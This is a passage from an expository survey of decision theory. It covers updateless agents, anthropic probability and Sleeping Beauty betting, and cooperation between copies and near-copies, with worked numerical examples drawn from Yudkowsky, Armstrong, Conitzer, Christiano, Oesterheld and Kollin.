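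A case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail shows why both changes matter. A researcher has the original source code of an AI that trades on the stock market. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. A policy of refusing to pay would keep the AI safe. An AI that judges policies only by their causal effects won't adopt this policy, because the researcher bases the prediction on the original code, and nothing the AI does once it is running can affect that prediction. An AI that also counts logical dependence will refuse, because it will expect the version the researcher is studying to reach the same conclusion as it does.

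An agent that chooses a whole policy no longer has to know how its output on 1 relates to its output on 2, but it still has to know what else in the world depends on its policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies from observation and experiment may be the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how an agent would do it, even in principle.

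### The number of policies

Ranking four policies is trivial, but the number rises extremely fast as an agent makes more observations. Suppose it acts five times and observes a 0 or a 1 after each act. It has observed nothing when it first acts. By its second act it has made one of two possible observations, by its third it has seen one of four possible sequences, and then one of eight and one of sixteen. A policy must therefore cover

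1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31

decision points. If the agent has two acts available at each, there are 2³¹ policies, or 2,147,483,648.

A computer that could evaluate a billion policies a second would rank them all in about two seconds. With a sixth step there would be 63 decision points, and the same computer would need about 292 years. With ten steps there would be 1,023 decision points, and the number of policies would have 308 digits.

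UDT1 needs far fewer evaluations. It compares two acts at each point it actually reaches, so it makes ten evaluations over five steps. If the value of a policy were a sum of separate parts, as with the umbrella, even planning for all 31 points in advance would take only 62 evaluations.

UDT1.1 also needs a prior detailed enough to evaluate every policy. In the most general case, what the agent observes next may depend on its entire policy, including what it would have done after observations it never makes. The prior must then give the probability of observing a 1 after each of the 31 points under each of the 2³¹ policies. That is about 67 billion numbers, all of which the agent must have before it observes anything.

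No shortcut for finding the best policy works in every possible world. Omega might pay only an agent whose policy matches a secret list at all 31 points. Changing one act would then help only if the other 30 were already right, so an agent that didn't know the list might have to try every policy. Attempts to make UDT1.1 practical therefore start by assuming that the world isn't like this.

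## 2009 to 2024: How to count copies without counting them twice

An agent wouldn't have to rank billions of policies if it could decide each case as it arose and still act as the best policy requires. To decide this way, it needs probabilities for which situation it is in, including which copy it is. The absent-minded driver did badly when he combined updated probabilities with control over both junctions. Agents with many copies can make the same mistake on a larger scale, and so can groups of ordinary people.

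### Ten people and one charity

Ten people want to raise money for the same charity. They go into separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. On heads, the experimenter picks one of them at random to be a "decider". On tails, the experimenter picks nine. Each person learns only whether they are a decider.

Every decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say "nay", the charity gets $700 however the coin landed. If they all say "yea", it gets $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

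Before the toss, a policy of saying "yea" is worth ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550. A policy of saying "nay" is worth $700, so the ten would agree on "nay".

Now one of them learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so she raises her probability of tails to 90%. She also expects any other deciders to reason as she does and give the same answer. "Nay" is still worth $700, but "yea" now seems to be worth

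0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

She says "yea", as does every other decider, and over many rounds the charity averages $550 instead of $700.

Her 90% is correct. If the experimenter repeated the game many times, nine in ten deciders would be in a round where the coin landed tails, and a decider making a private bet on the coin would do well to use that figure. Her mistake is in how she values the donation. Tails produces nine deciders but only one donation. She counts the nine deciders once when she raises the probability of tails, and again when she credits her own "yea" with the whole $1,000, which requires all nine to say "yea". The $910 is an average over deciders, (9 × $1,000 + 1 × $100)/10, which counts the single $1,000 donation nine times.

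An outsider could use the same evidence correctly. Suppose he opens one of the ten doors at random, sees whether the person inside is a decider, and then answers for the whole group. If he finds a decider, he should think tails 90% likely and say "yea", which really is worth $910. If he finds a non-decider, "yea" is worth only $190, so he should say "nay". On average he raises $805. He answers exactly once per round, however the coin landed. The deciders can't copy his method, because every round includes someone who learns that she is a decider, and only deciders answer.

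A decider who assumes she controls only her own answer, as a CDT agent would, also avoids the double count. If she expects any other deciders to say "nay", she should say it too. But if she expects them to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 to her and "nay" only $70, because on tails the charity would get nothing if she dissented. Both answers are stable, and her reasoning does not favour the better one.

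### Green rooms and marbles

LessWrong readers named this problem after Psy-Kosh, a contributor who was responding to a 2009 puzzle of Yudkowsky's about copies. In *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, Psy-Kosh questioned whether the puzzle needed copies in the first place. ("Anthropic" reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from which observer one is.)

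In Yudkowsky's version, the coin toss is a binary digit of pi that the agent doesn't know. On heads, 18 copies of the agent wake up in green rooms and 2 in red ones. On tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and does so if they all agree. The copies care about one another's money as much as their own.

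If they accept, they gain $12 in total on heads and lose $52 on tails, so the expected value of accepting before the coin is tossed is −$20. But a copy that wakes in a green room and updates on that evidence thinks heads is 90% likely, so it values the same deal at 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that he was double-counting the gains of his green-room copies. He dropped the idea because the reversal also occurs when the agent doesn't care about copies. Suppose the agent wants only paperclips, and the deal creates one on heads and destroys three on tails. The deal is worth −1 paperclip before updating and +0.6 after. Yudkowsky concluded that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on this kind of evidence, whatever it wanted.

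Yudkowsky seems to have dropped his first suspicion too quickly. On heads, eighteen copies together produce one paperclip, and each takes credit for all of it, just as the nine deciders each took credit for the whole donation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to him that each copy should count only its share of the responsibility, one eighteenth on heads and one half on tails. The deal is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, so the copy refuses. This is exactly a tenth of the ex ante value, because on average ten copies share the decision. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww", but he wasn't happy with his own conclusion either, because an agent that never updates on its own existence seems unable to rule out that it is a Boltzmann brain, a mind briefly assembled by random fluctuations.

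Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty people who draw marbles, without putting them back, from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red or the reverse. They may discuss their strategy beforehand. Those who draw green then face Yudkowsky's deal, with the same numbers. The reversal arises whenever the same evidence affects both how probable a world is and how many people in it take part in a joint decision. It does not depend on copying or consciousness, since it also occurs with ordinary people drawing marbles.

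### Betting on a calculator

EDT agents are especially prone to this mistake because they treat their own acts as evidence of what all their copies do. Suppose a universe is so large that it contains *N* copies of an agent, each of which assigns probability ½ to the same arithmetical statement. Each copy then consults a calculator that shows the right answer 99% of the time and errs at random. The agent's calculator shows "true". Every copy that saw "true" can now take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

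A lone gambler who was 99% confident would refuse, since the bet loses $9.01 on average. An EDT agent that updates, and wants its copies to win as much as possible in total, reasons differently. If the statement is true, 0.99*N* copies saw "true" and win $1 each. If it is false, only 0.01*N* copies saw "true", and together they lose $10*N*. The agent therefore values the bet at

0.99 × $0.99*N* − 0.01 × $10*N* = $0.88*N*,

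and accepts. It would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if it were 99.99% sure. The calculator's reliability enters once when the agent updates and again when it counts the copies that would bet alongside it. If the agent skips the update, the bet is worth ½ × $0.99*N* − ½ × $10*N*, or about −$4.5*N*. The most it would risk is then $99, exactly the lone gambler's limit.

The agent could also keep the update but count more copies as under its control. Suppose the copies that saw "false" reason the same way and can take the mirror-image bet. If the agent counts them too, then 0.99*N* copies win $1 and 0.01*N* lose $1,000 whether the statement is true or false. The total is −$9.01*N* either way, so the agent's confidence in the statement no longer matters. The double count arises only if the agent thinks it controls the copies that share its observation and no others.

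### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Philosophers have mostly used the Sleeping Beauty problem to debate how to count copies. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

Halfers say ½, because she knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing new. Thirders say ⅓, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. The absent-minded driver who gave probability 3/5 to being at the first junction was counting like a thirder, and the alternative rule Schwarz described for him is the halfer rule.

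Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets aside the question of probability and asks only what Beauty should do. His theory uses the ordinary probability of the coin toss, Beauty's preferences, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it.

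Suppose she wants the money for a cause that all her copies share. If her policy is to buy at price *x*, she loses *x* on heads, and on tails she gains 1 − *x* twice. The policy is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should pay up to £⅔. But if she wants her copies to be well off on average, and treats Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two people, the gain on tails counts only once. The policy is then worth ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and her limit is £½.

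The price for a selfish Beauty depends on what selfishness means. Armstrong imagines two people who are identical except for their names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On tails both exist, and on heads only one does, with each equally likely. If Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about Beauty, so she places no value on a heads world that contains Snow White instead. If she is "psychologically" selfish, she cares about whichever of them exists on heads, but on tails she cares only about herself.

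| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying at *x* | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause, or the total welfare of her copies | 1 − 3*x*/2 | £⅔ |
| The average welfare of her copies | ½ − *x* | £½ |
| Herself, physically | ½ − 3*x*/4 | £⅔ |
| Herself, psychologically | ½ − *x* | £½ |

A Beauty who cares about averages will pay more if she includes outsiders in the average. With Ω outsiders, she will pay up to 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds, which is £½ if there are none, about 65p if there are ten, and close to £⅔ if there are very many. Armstrong compares this to a familiar difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities can change with the group of observers they compare themselves to.

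Armstrong derives these prices using three principles. The first is that Beauty can commit her future selves to an act as long as they remember the commitment and share her preferences. The second is that how a decision problem came about doesn't matter if the agents, choices and consequences are the same. The third is that agents should make the same choice in two problems that give them the same possible joint decisions with the same payoffs. He needs the third only for selfish copies, who don't share one another's preferences. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object to it, because it already treats the copies' decisions as linked.

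Armstrong's approach explains why halfers and thirders can both point to bets that seem to support them. But it doesn't settle what Beauty should believe, and it turns part of their dispute into one about values. This is hardest for selfish agents, who must first decide which possible people count as themselves. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept.

The choice of values matters a great deal when the numbers are large. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, two theories of physics look equally good, but one implies a universe of a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" who counts like a thirder will bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, before anyone has done an experiment. If philosophers are equally common in both universes and each wants to maximise their combined winnings, those odds are right by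 the same reasoning as with the coupon. Even odds are right if the philosophers care about average winnings instead, or if each universe would contain only one such philosopher.

Armstrong extends his theory to near-copies using what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will decide alike will both cooperate, so they do decide alike. If they believe they will decide differently, both will defect, which makes the belief false. An anthropic decision theory agent accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent that does the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities.

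Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. They can still assume that they will decide alike at any price below £⅔ or above about 72p. Armstrong doesn't claim this is the ideal theory for agents who differ, because they would also need a fair way to divide the gains from cooperating.

### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

Now suppose that Beauty wants only to maximize her total winnings. At every awakening she can take a bet that wins $10 if the coin landed tails and loses $*L* if it landed heads. She wakes twice on tails and so wins twice, which means that, judged before the experiment, the bet breaks even at *L* = $20. CDT counts only the bet she is taking now, while EDT counts all the bets she will take if she takes this one. The largest *L* she will accept therefore depends on both her decision theory and the probability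 she assigns to tails.

| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | ½ × $10 = ½ × *L*, so $10 | ½ × $20 = ½ × *L*, so $20 |
| Thirder | ⅔ × $10 = ⅓ × *L*, so $20 | ⅔ × $20 = ⅓ × *L*, so $40 |

A causal halfer never counts the second awakening, and an evidential thirder counts it twice. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both count it once and give the right limit.

A bookmaker can exploit both mistaken combinations with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. On Sunday he offers Beauty an even $15 bet that the coin will land tails. If she is a causal halfer, he then offers her an even $10 bet on heads at each awakening. She considers all these bets fair, so a few cents would persuade her to take them. On heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she is $5 down either way.

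For an evidential thirder, he reverses the Sunday bet, and at each awakening he offers her a bet that wins $5 if the coin landed tails and loses $20 if it landed heads. If it landed heads, she wins $15 on the Sunday bet and loses $20 at her one awakening. If it landed tails, she loses $15 on the Sunday bet and wins $5 at each of her two awakenings. She too loses $5 either way.

Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that causal decision theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved the claim about causal decision theorists for a class of problems he calls additive games, in which Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she sees later, and her total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs for each awakening. A causal thirder always maximises her ex ante payoff in such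 games, but a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. Each awakening contributes to the ex ante payoff in proportion to the probability of the coin outcome that leads to it, and a thirder weights awakenings in the same proportion. A halfer also divides by the number of awakenings under that outcome, so she gives too little weight to outcomes that wake her often.

Evidential thirders have a further problem if they can make copies of themselves. Suppose such an agent has $10 to give to charity, or to spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning the charity $100. The ticket is worth only $1. But the agent can adopt the plan of buying it and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies of itself in exactly its present state of mind. Given that plan, most of the instances that might be having its present thoughts exist after a win, so it gives winning a probability of

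(1,001 × 0.01)/(1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.91.

It therefore values the ticket at $91 and buys it. This looks like wishful thinking, since making the copies does nothing for the charity.

Not everyone concludes that EDT agents should stop updating in this way. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a LessWrong essay, argues that such rules of belief have an independent justification, and that working badly with EDT is no reason to give them up. It also questions why people are so confident about the matter. It is fair to say that what is true shouldn't depend on how an agent makes decisions, but someone who accepts this still has to explain how an evidential thirder should bet. The lottery ticket suggests that such an agent can't maximise expected value in the usual way.

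The evidential halfer can also go wrong. Conitzer imagines tossing a three-sided coin. On heads Beauty wakes once in a white room, on tails she wakes once in a black room, and on edge she wakes once in each. Pressing Left pays $3 per awakening on heads or tails, and pressing Right pays $2 per awakening on edge. Before the toss, pressing Left everywhere has an expected value of $2, and pressing Right everywhere has an expected value of $1.33.

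Beauty wakes in a white room, rules out tails, and gives heads and edge ½ each. Her situation in a black room would be symmetrical, so she takes her choice as evidence of what she does there too. She values Left at ½ × $3 = $1.50 and Right at ½ × $4 = $2, so she presses Right. She has ruled out tails, where only her black-room self acts, but still claims control over that self in the world where both act. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) uses this kind of symmetry to construct bets that guarantee a loss for evidential decision theorists, whether they are halfers or thirders.

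The example also works with mathematical proofs in place of rooms. One copy could try to prove one statement and another copy a second, and only the copies that succeed would get to choose. "Heads" would then mean that only the first statement is true, and "edge" that both are. An EDT agent can therefore get into the same trouble by updating on what it has worked out, even if it has observed nothing.

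### Best policies are stable, but stable policies may be bad

Additive games leave out most problems in which copies need to coordinate. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof that the driver's best plan is stable covers these problems too, provided the agent can randomise. It follows that every policy an updateless agent could choose is stable for a causal thirder, as Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, showed in 2016. In 2022 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave an exact condition, which Cooper and colleagues restate.

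The simplest version assumes that all the agent's instances are exact copies with the same observation, that each randomises independently, and that the problem eventually ends. Suppose the agent follows a policy π. For each situation *s* that it might be in, let *N*(*s*) be the expected number of times it will be there. A thirder's probability of being in *s* is *N*(*s*) divided by *N*, the expected total number of decisions. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the expected payoff from doing *a* once in *s* and following π everywhere else, and let V(*s*) be the expected payoff from following π in *s* as well. A causal thirder thinks that doing *a* now would improve on π by

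Σ [*N*(*s*)/*N*] × [Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)].

Now suppose a planner changes the policy before the start, so that every instance does *a* slightly more often. For a very small change, the planner can ignore the chance that two instances deviate on the same run. The ex ante value then changes at the rate

Σ *N*(*s*) × [Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)].

The two expressions differ only by the factor *N*, so they have the same sign. A policy is therefore stable for a causal thirder exactly when this rate is zero or negative for every act. The best policy meets this condition, because if the rate were positive for some act, a small shift towards that act would improve the policy.

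However, a policy can meet the condition without being the best. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings game, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, with no memory of the other awakenings. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she expects to press Right on the other two occasions, she should press it now as well, to get $100 instead of nothing. Always pressing Right is therefore stable, although always pressing Left would pay twice as much.

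If she can't randomise, her best policy is to press Left every time. That policy isn't stable, because pressing Right once would raise her payoff to $300, so a causal thirder would abandon it. If she can randomise, her best policy is to press Right with probability about 0.15, which is worth about $221 and is stable, as the theorem requires.

Halfers and thirders agree about this game because it always has three awakenings. Conitzer uses it to warn against inferring the right beliefs from the best payoffs. Suppose Beauty plays Three Awakenings with probability 99%, and otherwise gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she understands this and can't randomise, she will press Right every time, for an average of $99. If she mixes up the two probabilities, she will press Left every time and average $201, but the higher payoff isn't evidence that her mistaken belief is correct.

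A similar result holds for halfers who use evidential decision theory (EDT). When the coin leads to several awakenings with the same observation, a halfer divides that outcome's weight by the number of awakenings. EDT multiplies it by the same number because the choice applies to all of them, so the two factors cancel and leave the ex ante value. This holds only if the agent treats its choice as evidence solely about instances with the same observation, a condition that fails in the three-sided coin case.

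Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, generalised Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players. They proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of each of the four kinds they defined, so an agent that wants a stable policy for such a game can always find one in principle.

### When the others aren't exact copies

Predictors and near-copies depend on an agent's policy less directly than exact copies do. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent could still justify the best policy by adopting suitable beliefs about where or what it might be.

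In their simplest example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is only 75% accurate. Taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $251,000. One way to get that accuracy is for the predictor to toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. A thirder then gives probability ⅓ to being the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it isn't, so the agent values it at

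⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

more than two-boxing. The true ex ante difference is $499,000, exactly 1.5 times as much, and 1.5 is the expected number of instances. As in the theorem, the thirder's figure is the ex ante figure divided by how many times the agent expects to choose.

Other kinds of dependence need more simulations. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to stay silent. Theodora makes the choice twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she thinks that Theodora will stay silent on each occasion with probability

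1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore regard herself as one of seven instances, six of them in Theodora's simulations. With those beliefs, CDT allows her to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last is the best policy, worth about 2.19 ex ante, while 0.36 is the worst policy she could follow, worth about 1.68. CDT allows 0.36 because the slope of the ex ante value is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

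A finite number of simulations can reproduce only certain polynomials, so for other cases Cooper and colleagues propose "generalised generalised thirding", which needs no simulations. The agent considers a small change in its own policy and asks how strongly each part of the world that depends on it would respond. It then multiplies the usual thirder weight for being that part by the strength of that response. They prove that if the dependence is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, a policy is stable under these beliefs exactly when its ex ante value has no upward slope in the direction of any act, so the best policy is always stable.

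They also prove that the method can't cover every case. Suppose a theory of belief always assigns some probability to being an exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. If the dependence can jump as the policy changes, there is a problem in which no such theory lets CDT endorse the best policy. The assumption that different choices are randomised independently is also essential.

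Even where the theorem applies, it may show less about belief than it seems to. Infinitely many sets of weights are acceptable for the same problem, so the theorem doesn't single out one probability that Dorothea ought to have. To work out any of these sets, she must also know how Theodora's policy varies with her own, and with that knowledge she could calculate the best policy directly. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, and they find them, but an updateless agent doesn't need the justification.

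When an agent might make several different observations, their method treats each one separately and holds the policy for the others fixed, so it can get stuck as UDT1 does. In Dai's number game, for instance, tossing a fair coin for both numbers is stable, although it is worth $5 and the best policies are worth $10.

Deciding case by case may not save the agent much calculation either. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that a causal thirder's stable policies are the points that meet the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Finding the best of these policies is NP-hard, as is finding even one stable policy for an evidential halfer, which means that no known method can do either efficiently in every case. An agent that reasons from wherever it finds itself can therefore check that its policy meets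 the first-order conditions. But a policy that is worse than all similar policies can meet them too, and in the worst case the agent has no known quick way to find out whether a very different policy would be better. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) continues this work on the complexity of equilibria for agents that forget.

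## 2017 to 2025: Cooperation with copies that have diverged

Copies of an agent start with the same goal and prior, but they grow less alike the longer they live apart. This matters less if they share a goal, because they then only need to coordinate who does what. If each copy wants things for itself, it also needs a reason to give anything up.

### Copies with a common goal

Dai's number game was a pure coordination problem. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) adapts a larger one from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike and can't communicate each receive a letter inviting them to reply. If exactly five reply, those five get $1 billion each. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

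Suppose all twenty decide to maximise their total winnings. That goal tells them that five people should reply, but not which five. Since they are all in the same position, the best they can do is reply with some probability *p*. The chance of exactly five replies is then

15,504 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵,

where 15,504 is the number of ways to pick five people from twenty. This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it is about 20%.

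Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. Before turning it over, each person can adopt the policy of replying only if the number is 5 or lower, which guarantees exactly five replies. As in Dai's game, only exact copies can rely on making the same arbitrary choice, so near-copies should pick a set of numbers that stands out, such as 1 to 5.

Everyone's chance of winning rises from 5% to 25%, and nobody wants to abandon the policy after seeing their number. Someone who finds a 14 gains nothing by sending a sixth reply, because it would spoil the prize. In the colour game, by contrast, a copy that sees red is always better off keeping its dollar.

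An agent's influence on its exact copies can affect what it should do, even though they share its values. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a set of replies to common objections, remarks that shared values make this influence irrelevant. But the people with unnumbered letters share a goal once they agree to maximise the total, and each still has to choose *p* on the assumption that the others will choose the same *p*.

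### Three reasons to give

In December 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out three reasons why someone might cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two civilisations glimpse each other through a wormhole and will never meet again, and one person from each plays. A player who cooperates takes on a 1% risk of death, while a player who defects imposes a 2% risk on the other, so defecting is safer for each player whatever the other does.

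The simplest reason to cooperate is kindness. Let *K* be the value a player puts on the other's survival, as a fraction of the value he puts on his own. Cooperating adds 1% to his own risk and subtracts 2% from the other's, so kindness alone is enough reason to cooperate if *K* is above ½.

Another reason is correlation. Let *C* be the amount by which a player's own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates:

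*C* = P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect).

We can call this the player's influence on the other. An EDT agent that cares only about itself should cooperate if *C* is above ½.

The last reason is reciprocity. The other player may try to predict the agent's choice and cooperate only if the agent seems likely to cooperate. The agent's choice is then evidence about the prediction, and so about the other player's response. If *R* is the influence that works through the prediction, Christiano's combined rule is to cooperate when *K* + *C* + *R* is above ½. The sum slightly overstates the case for cooperating because it leaves out the extra risk the other player takes on by cooperating in return, which a kind player would also care about.

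Two copies can correlate even if neither can predict the other. Reciprocity is possible between players with little in common, but they must understand each other very well, and at least one must make its choice depend on its prediction of the other. A commenter doubted that correlation and reciprocity were clearly distinct, arguing that someone who learned to be kind by dealing with kind people is relying on a sort of prediction. Christiano conceded that "similarity" would have been a better name than "correlation", but maintained that the difference was real.

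He thought *C* might be extremely small between strangers, and that *R* would rarely be large either. Another commenter replied that people predict their friends' choices quite well. Christiano answered that such predictions rest mostly on things like past behaviour, which the present decision can't affect. This seems right, and it means that people don't gain much influence just because someone predicts them well.

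Oesterheld shows that a selfish EDT agent should cooperate when its influence is above *b*/*B*, where *B* is what the other agent gains if it cooperates and *b* is what it gains itself by defecting. This threshold is ½ in Christiano's game and 1/10 in the colour game.

In a very large universe, even tiny amounts of kindness and correlation may be enough. Suppose many pairs of players face Christiano's dilemma in distant places, and the agent cares a little about all of them. If it cooperates, it should expect slightly more cooperation everywhere. The benefits fall on players in general, while the costs fall on those who resemble the agent. Cooperating is worthwhile if

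2 × E[*C*] × E[*K*] > E[*C* × *K*],

where E is an average over all the players, including the agent itself, for whom *C* and *K* are both 1. Suppose that *C* and *K* are 0.01 for everybody else. With 100 players the left side is about 0.0008 and the right side about 0.0101, so the agent should defect. With a million players the left side is 0.0002 and the right side 0.0001, so it should cooperate.

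This idea, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, gives little support to an agent that cares only about itself. The right side also rises if the agent cares most about the players who resemble it. Nobody has measured these quantities, and Christiano acknowledged that the whole account might well be wrong.

### How knowledge destroys influence

An agent's influence on others also depends on what it already knows about them. Oesterheld shows this with a donation game for twenty people who think alike. Each sends either a C, which gives every other player $2, or a D, which gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone sends a C, but only $5 if everyone sends a D. A selfish EDT agent should send a C if doing so raises each other player's probability of sending one by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

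One player writes a C on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker says he and his colleagues have been betting on these games for years and now predict them almost perfectly. He tells the player 18 of the other 19 players will defect, and hands the card back. Should the player change it?

For an EDT agent, the question is whether

E[number of other cooperators | I cooperate, and the postal worker's report]

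is noticeably higher than

E[number of other cooperators | I defect, and the postal worker's report].

The report is much better evidence about the others than the player's own choice, so the player should defect. The same would be true if the postal worker had said that all the others would cooperate.

Nearly all the players defect because the postal workers tell each of them something similar. Any one player would gain from being the only one to know what the others will do, but all of them lose when they all know it. Oesterheld summarizes this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". Dai's example of a player who simulates its opponent has the same structure, except that the player learns from its own calculation instead of from a postal worker.

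A player who resolves to cooperate before hearing the prediction avoids the problem, provided the others are likely to do the same. An updateless agent does not need to resolve this in advance, because it chooses its policy as if it had not yet heard the postal worker.

### Restoring the symmetry

Copies can also lose influence over each other because their positions differ. Oesterheld imagines a long list of people who think alike, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody knows their own position. Someone before a selfish EDT agent on the list is probably reasoning the same way, so the agent should give.

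Now suppose everyone learns their position. Number 1 has nobody before her, so she can't gain from anyone's generosity, and she keeps her $2. Number 2 works this out and keeps his $2, as does Number 3, and so on down the list. Number 42 keeps the money only because he has thought about what the 41 people before him will do. If the list has 100 names, a policy of giving in every position yields an average of $4.95 per person, compared with $2 for a policy of keeping.

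In this sense, updatelessness widens cooperation. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that it arguably makes many interactions more symmetrical, and EDT agents need that symmetry to cooperate. Number 1 and Number 42 face different problems once they know their positions. If they choose by their prior, both ask what people on such a list should do and reach the same answer, so Number 1 gives away $2 and gets nothing back.

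Updatelessness can also increase the gains for agents that would have cooperated anyway. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. One values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other values vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each can press one button to send itself one unit of cake, or another to send the other agent 1.2 units. Their reasoning is perfectly correlated. Suppose the two flavours are equally likely, and the machine turns out to make vanilla.

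| What the two agents do | Strawberry-lover's utility | Vanilla-lover's utility | Value to each before they know the flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

If they start reasoning after they learn the flavour, they can still agree to send each other cake, since both gain. But the strawberry-lover has no selfish reason to accept the third arrangement, which is best for both agents ex ante. Learning the flavour does harm even though both agents learn it, because each agent then knows which side of the bargain it is on.

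The same device can help with games whose two sides differ from the start. If each agent chooses a policy for both roles, such as "cooperate as player 1 and cooperate as player 2", the larger game is symmetrical. But each agent's prior must assign a high enough probability to having been in the other role. Dai's two agents with different preferences never shared an earlier standpoint, so giving them such a prior would be an extra assumption about what they ought to ignore.

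### Near-copies that follow the same theory

In the cases so far, an agent could be fairly sure that the other reasoned as it did. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022), Sylvester Kollin argues that the effects of small differences in reasoning vary greatly with the kind of dependence an agent counts.

Real agents cannot carry out an ideal updateless theory exactly. They have to take shortcuts, such as sampling some possible outcomes instead of considering them all, and two agents will usually take different ones. Their programs are then different approximations of the same ideal. In Kollin's diagrams, both approximations depend on the ideal theory, but neither depends on the other.

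If both agents count only logical effects, both defect. Each imagines setting its own program's output and asks what else would change. The other agent runs a different program, which doesn't take that output as an input, so the other agent's act stays the same. Each agent therefore concludes that defecting gives it higher utility.

An updateless agent that counts correlation reaches a different answer. Let *a* be the probability that each approximation gives the ideal theory's answer, and suppose the two make their errors independently. If the agent initially thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend paying or keeping, the two agents match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², and the agent's influence over the other is (2*a* − 1)². When *a* is 90%, the agents match 82% of the time, and the influence is 0.64. With the stakes of the colour game, paying is then worth $5.40 more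 than keeping, and it remains better as long as *a* is above about 66%.

Kollin considers several ways in which agents that count only logical effects might still cooperate. One is that they use exactly the same approximation of the ideal theory. With the colour game's stakes, a 10% chance of that would be enough for them to cooperate, but Kollin thinks the chance is far smaller, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and any difference breaks the logical link between the agents. Another is that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin replies that they would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in the same place.

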